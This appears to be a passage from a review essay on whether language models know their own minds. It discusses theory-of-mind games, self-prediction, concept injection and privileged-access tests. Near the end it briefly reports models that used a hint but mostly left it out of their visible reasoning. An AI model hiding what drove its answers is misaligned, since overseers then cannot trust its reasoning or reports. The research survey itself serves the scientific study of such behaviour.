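Ackerman ran two control experiments that bear on these explanations. In the first, six models answered questions about the same stories in words, so points no longer mattered. They were right 95.0 per cent of the time when asked whether B knew for certain what was in the container, but only 61.5 per cent of the time when asked the same about themselves. The points therefore can't explain the whole gap. The difference between described and undescribed events remains a possible explanation, since the stories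 were the same.

The second control replaced each story with a list of what every player knew. When A had left, the list restated what the container had held and added that things can happen while A is out of the room. Six of the seven capable models then chose correctly every time, though DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60 to 43 per cent. The models can evidently take into account that they might have missed something, but the list raised that possibility, so the control doesn't explain why they hadn't inferred it from the story.

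In the true-belief stories, where B's information is still correct, models often paid to inform B anyway. They treated an absent teammate as needing help but didn't treat themselves that way when they were absent, which counts somewhat against the missing-information explanation. However, a model that already knows the answer may share it too readily, and Ackerman notes that models without written reasoning tend to tell automatically.

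In a better test, A and B would leave together while C and D stayed behind, and the model would be asked whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If it answers "yes" about B as readily as about itself, its problem is with handling undescribed events. If it answers "no" about B but still "yes" about itself, the case that it lacks a self-model is much stronger.

Oddly, seven weaker models did better than the capable ones when asked in words about their own knowledge, averaging 73.8 per cent. The capable models may interpret stories more confidently, or the weaker ones may say "no" more readily. Either way, Ackerman has found a real failure, but "a missing self-model" is only one possible description of it. The models resemble the young children who claimed to know which of two toys was in a box, since both had a plausible answer available.

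The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. No one seems to have published a rerun of the study on those. Ackerman doesn't claim that models are inherently unable to represent their own knowledge without written reasoning, and recommends testing new models.

### Claiming to have a mind

Claiming to be conscious is different from representing oneself as not knowing what is in a box. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared versions of three small models that differed in how much of a mind they attributed to themselves. Some versions rated themselves much higher on consciousness, sentience, agency and similar traits, but their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not differ significantly from those of the others. They scored about four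 points lower on one test, a difference that narrowly missed significance, so a small effect remains possible.

This is a dissociation between understanding others and describing oneself as having a mind, but it isn't evidence about self-modeling in Ackerman's sense. A model could deny being conscious and still know that it hadn't seen what happened in the room. The questionnaire answers may not even be about the particular model, since Kim and colleagues found that models gave similar ratings to their own consciousness and that of chatbots in general.

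Research on what happens inside models hasn't filled this gap. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 48 models, those that did better on theory-of-mind tests also did better at working out what speakers mean (*r* = 0.68). It also reports suggestive evidence that the two abilities share internal mechanisms. A model may therefore reuse its representations of mental states for several purposes, as a mindreading-first theorist would expect. But the researchers didn't ask the models about themselves, so the experiments don't show that self-attribution is one of those purposes.

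### Predicting oneself and being predicted

Ackerman's game doesn't require privileged access. Everything A knows is in the story, and any reader could work out that A might be ignorant. To test for privileged access, researchers compare a model's reports about itself with reports about it from another model that has the same public evidence.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own hypothetical answers. A model might continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". In a separate conversation, the experimenters ask what the second character of its answer to the same prompt would be, without letting it write out the answer first. The correct reply is "o".

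The models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until Binder and colleagues trained them on examples of it. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of question then rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Binder and colleagues also trained other models on the same examples, and every model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. Llama 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable.

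Binder and colleagues also changed a trained model's behaviour without giving it any new examples of self-prediction, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about its old habits shouldn't have done this. However, the models were bad at predicting features of long outputs, such as a story.

The researchers suggest that a model might work out its answer internally and then read off the second character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would count as privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the answer from the question, but distinguishes it from a second-order computation, which is about the model's own processing. A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* similarly suspects that the model treats the question as "what is the second character of the next country?"

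This closely resembles Gordon's ascent routine. The model works out which country comes next, and an outsider who would give a different answer is at a disadvantage. But the model doesn't need to represent its answer as something it would say, or represent itself at all.

### Comparing near-identical models

The outside model in Binder's experiment may also have predicted less accurately simply because it was a different model. If GPT-4o would itself have continued the list with "Chad", it will tend to predict "h" as the second letter of the other model's answer. A fairer comparison would use an observer almost identical to the model it is predicting.

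Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took this approach with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Each model compared pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical. The researchers measured its preference directly, by how probable it found each sentence:

ΔDirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

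They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other (ΔMeta). If model A can introspect, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model, B.

The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers about grammar predicted the other's probabilities, but a model's answers had no further advantage in predicting its own. An experiment on predicting words gave the same result. The models judged grammar quite accurately, so they understood the questions, but their answers seemed to come from general knowledge of English rather than from the probabilities they used when writing.

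Unlike Binder's models, these had no special training in self-prediction, so they might have had information about themselves that they hadn't learned to report. But even training doesn't always give a model an advantage in judging its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes two small models that were each trained to judge claims about their own behaviour and the other's. Each judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself.

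Models' reports of their own temperature setting also rest on public evidence. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated Comșa and Shanahan's elephant test with four newer models, but asked for factual, neutral or crazy sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. Their reports were no more accurate than other models' judgments about them, and no better than chance.

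These researchers compare the original case to a man who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on him while he slept, and says he has a fever. He is right, and his fever caused the reading, but he learned about it the way a nurse would. They propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

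This definition is useful for deciding whether to trust a model's self-reports, but it doesn't match Carruthers's, because a person could meet it just by interpreting her own inner speech.

### Detecting an artificial thought

Researchers can also plant something inside a model that doesn't appear in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection:

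1. The experimenter records a model's internal activity while it reads text in capital letters, and subtracts its activity while it reads a comparison text. The difference represents the concept "all caps".
2. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that someone may inject a thought into it, and asks whether it notices one.
3. While the model answers, the experimenter adds the recorded pattern to its activity.

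Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported noticing an injected thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was of the right strength and at the right depth in the network.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must be internal to the model rather than run through its earlier words. The model must also represent the state *as* its own, so that the report isn't just a direct effect of the injected concept on the next word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition. A model that was merely biased towards writing "shouting" might write it, but it would have to recognise something unusual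 to answer "yes" when asked whether it had noticed a thought.

A second experiment more directly tested whether the model knew its own intentions. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the model must have used information about its earlier internal state.

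This is good evidence for privileged access, but less clearly evidence against a mindreading-first account. The model could have detected that bread was already "on its mind" and inferred that it had meant to write the word, which Carruthers's theory would allow. The model was also wrong about its intention, since the concept came from an experimenter. People make a similar mistake when they take a planted cue as a sign of what they had intended.

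Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, that injection is unnatural, and that any further description models give of the thought may be made up. A simple mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain the successes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that, after training, the components that detect anomalies also helped models report ordinary internal signals. So the mechanism may be useful for more than detecting injected thoughts, at least in models that have learned to use it.

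### Reporting a learned preference

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a connection between decisions and reports without injecting anything. They trained a model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data showed which choices were correct but didn't describe anyone's preferences. In separate conversations, the experimenters asked the model how much each feature mattered.

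The model's choices became accurate before its reports did. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model hadn't been trained to make reports. It couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading its choices, because the choices and reports were in separate conversations.

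Further experiments suggested that the reports improved because they came partly from the same stored preferences as the decisions. The parts of the network that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in models with accurate reports than in models with inaccurate ones, with average similarity scores of 0.34 and 0.08. This overlap makes it less likely that the accurate models had simply learned a separate fact about what they preferred.

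But the preferences belonged to Gregor Samsa, and the model reported what he would want using the same information with which it had chosen for him. This is self-knowledge in the sense that the report contains information about how the model makes decisions, but the model need not have attributed any preference to itself. If AI assistants are characters that a language model has learned to produce, the same question arises about whether the model attributes a preference to itself when an assistant says what it wants.

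### Private information that models may not use

A model might contain private information that doesn't reach its reports. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. They then tried to make the same prediction from the activity of a different model reading the same question.

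Over whole sets of questions, the target model's own activity gave no reliable advantage over an outside model's in predicting whether the target would answer correctly. But similar models tend to find the same questions hard, and on about 80 per cent of the factual questions both were right or both were wrong. An outside model's signs of its own difficulty could therefore stand in for the target's. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the target's own activity did better on factual questions, closing about 5 per cent of the gap between the best outside prediction and a perfect one. It gave no advantage in mathematics.

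This result makes sense if factual success depends on whether a particular model has stored a particular fact, while anyone who reads a mathematical problem can see how difficult it is. It also shows how a comparison with an outsider can miss private information. However, the classifier used that information, not the model. Similarly, a brain scan might reveal that someone is about to forget a name without her knowing it.

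Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models can control their internal states. A model had to repeat one sentence 50 times and try to raise the score it received after each repetition. The model didn't know that the score depended on whether its internal activity looked more like a response to positive or to negative text, or on a similar contrast in morality or truth. An outsider who saw only the sentences and scores couldn't have told what the score measured.

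Four models produced a significant effect in 45 of 120 settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, while the larger Qwen3-32B accounted for only six. This is weak evidence of control. Even a strong effect wouldn't have shown much about self-knowledge, because people in similar experiments learn to change their brain activity without knowing what they are changing.

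### What a failure to beat the observer shows

If a model describes itself no better than an outsider does with the same evidence, its self-reports probably rest on that evidence and on general knowledge about systems of its kind. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in other tests. Their predictions correlated 0.19 with what they did, while those of an outside model that read the same record correlated 0.28. The outside model may just have been better at analysing the record, but the models also did no better with their own record than with another model's, so they don't seem to have drawn on any extra knowledge of themselves.

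Mindreading-first theorists say people know their own attitudes in much the same way, except that people also have private evidence, such as inner speech. A model that knows itself no better than an outsider does therefore lacks an advantage that Carruthers thinks people have. If a model does know itself better, it is a counterexample to his view only if it had no private cues to interpret.

Written reasoning that only the model can see would be such a cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Private reasoning may account for some of this advantage, but it can't account for all of it, because the Gemma 3 models showed the advantage without writing any reasoning first.

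A model's private reasoning also doesn't always reveal why it did something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used a hint about the answer but mentioned it in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings, these models may be wrong only about the causes of their behavior.

A model may also fail to beat the observer simply because the two models are too alike, or because nobody has trained it to report the private information it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable. That seems right, since the results don't support one general answer for every model and every kind of state.

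### Whether any result favours self-first

Ackerman's results fit a mindreading-first account of these models quite well. The models have a concept of ignorance and apply it to B. They often don't apply it to themselves, but some do once they can write out that they have left the room and that the others may have moved something. These models then reach a conclusion about A by reasoning that would work for anyone. Models that wrote "I" also tended to do better than those that wrote "you", unless they used "I" mostly to insist that they knew. Listing itself among the players may help a model apply the concept to itself, though this is only a correlation.

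Lindsey's experiments come closest to counting against a mindreading-first account, but an injected concept may be more like an image than a belief, and the judgement about "bread" may have been an inference. Accounts with one mechanism and two modes of access explain these results more simply: some models have a weak inner channel for certain kinds of states. These accounts can also explain Ackerman's results, since the self-knowledge task didn't require such a channel. But they were always likely to fit mixed results.

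The gap between self and other seems to support two separate mechanisms. Ackerman also found that when models answered without written reasoning, their scores on their own knowledge didn't correlate with their scores on any other task. But nearly all those scores were close to chance, so the differences between them were mostly noise and couldn't correlate strongly with anything. Written reasoning improved both self-modeling and modeling of others, which might reflect a shared mechanism or better general reasoning.

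None of the results favours Goldman's self-first account. In Binder's experiment, models predicted their own answers better than outsiders did, but nobody showed that they relied on this ability when understanding others. In Ackerman's game, models recognised a teammate's ignorance but not their own, the opposite of what we would expect if they had to identify ignorance in themselves first. This result doesn't refute Goldman's account, because the models may understand the teammate through something more like a theory, in which case the account makes no prediction about them. Gordon's version of simulation fits Binder's results better, since it doesn't require self-knowledge.

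To support Goldman's account, researchers would have to find a model that simulates other people, impair its ability to identify its own states, and show that it then misjudges the same states in others while its general reasoning stays intact. Kim and colleagues came closest by changing what models claimed about their own minds. The models still understood others about as well as before, but the study measured those claims with a questionnaire about consciousness, which doesn't test whether a model can tell what it believes or wants.
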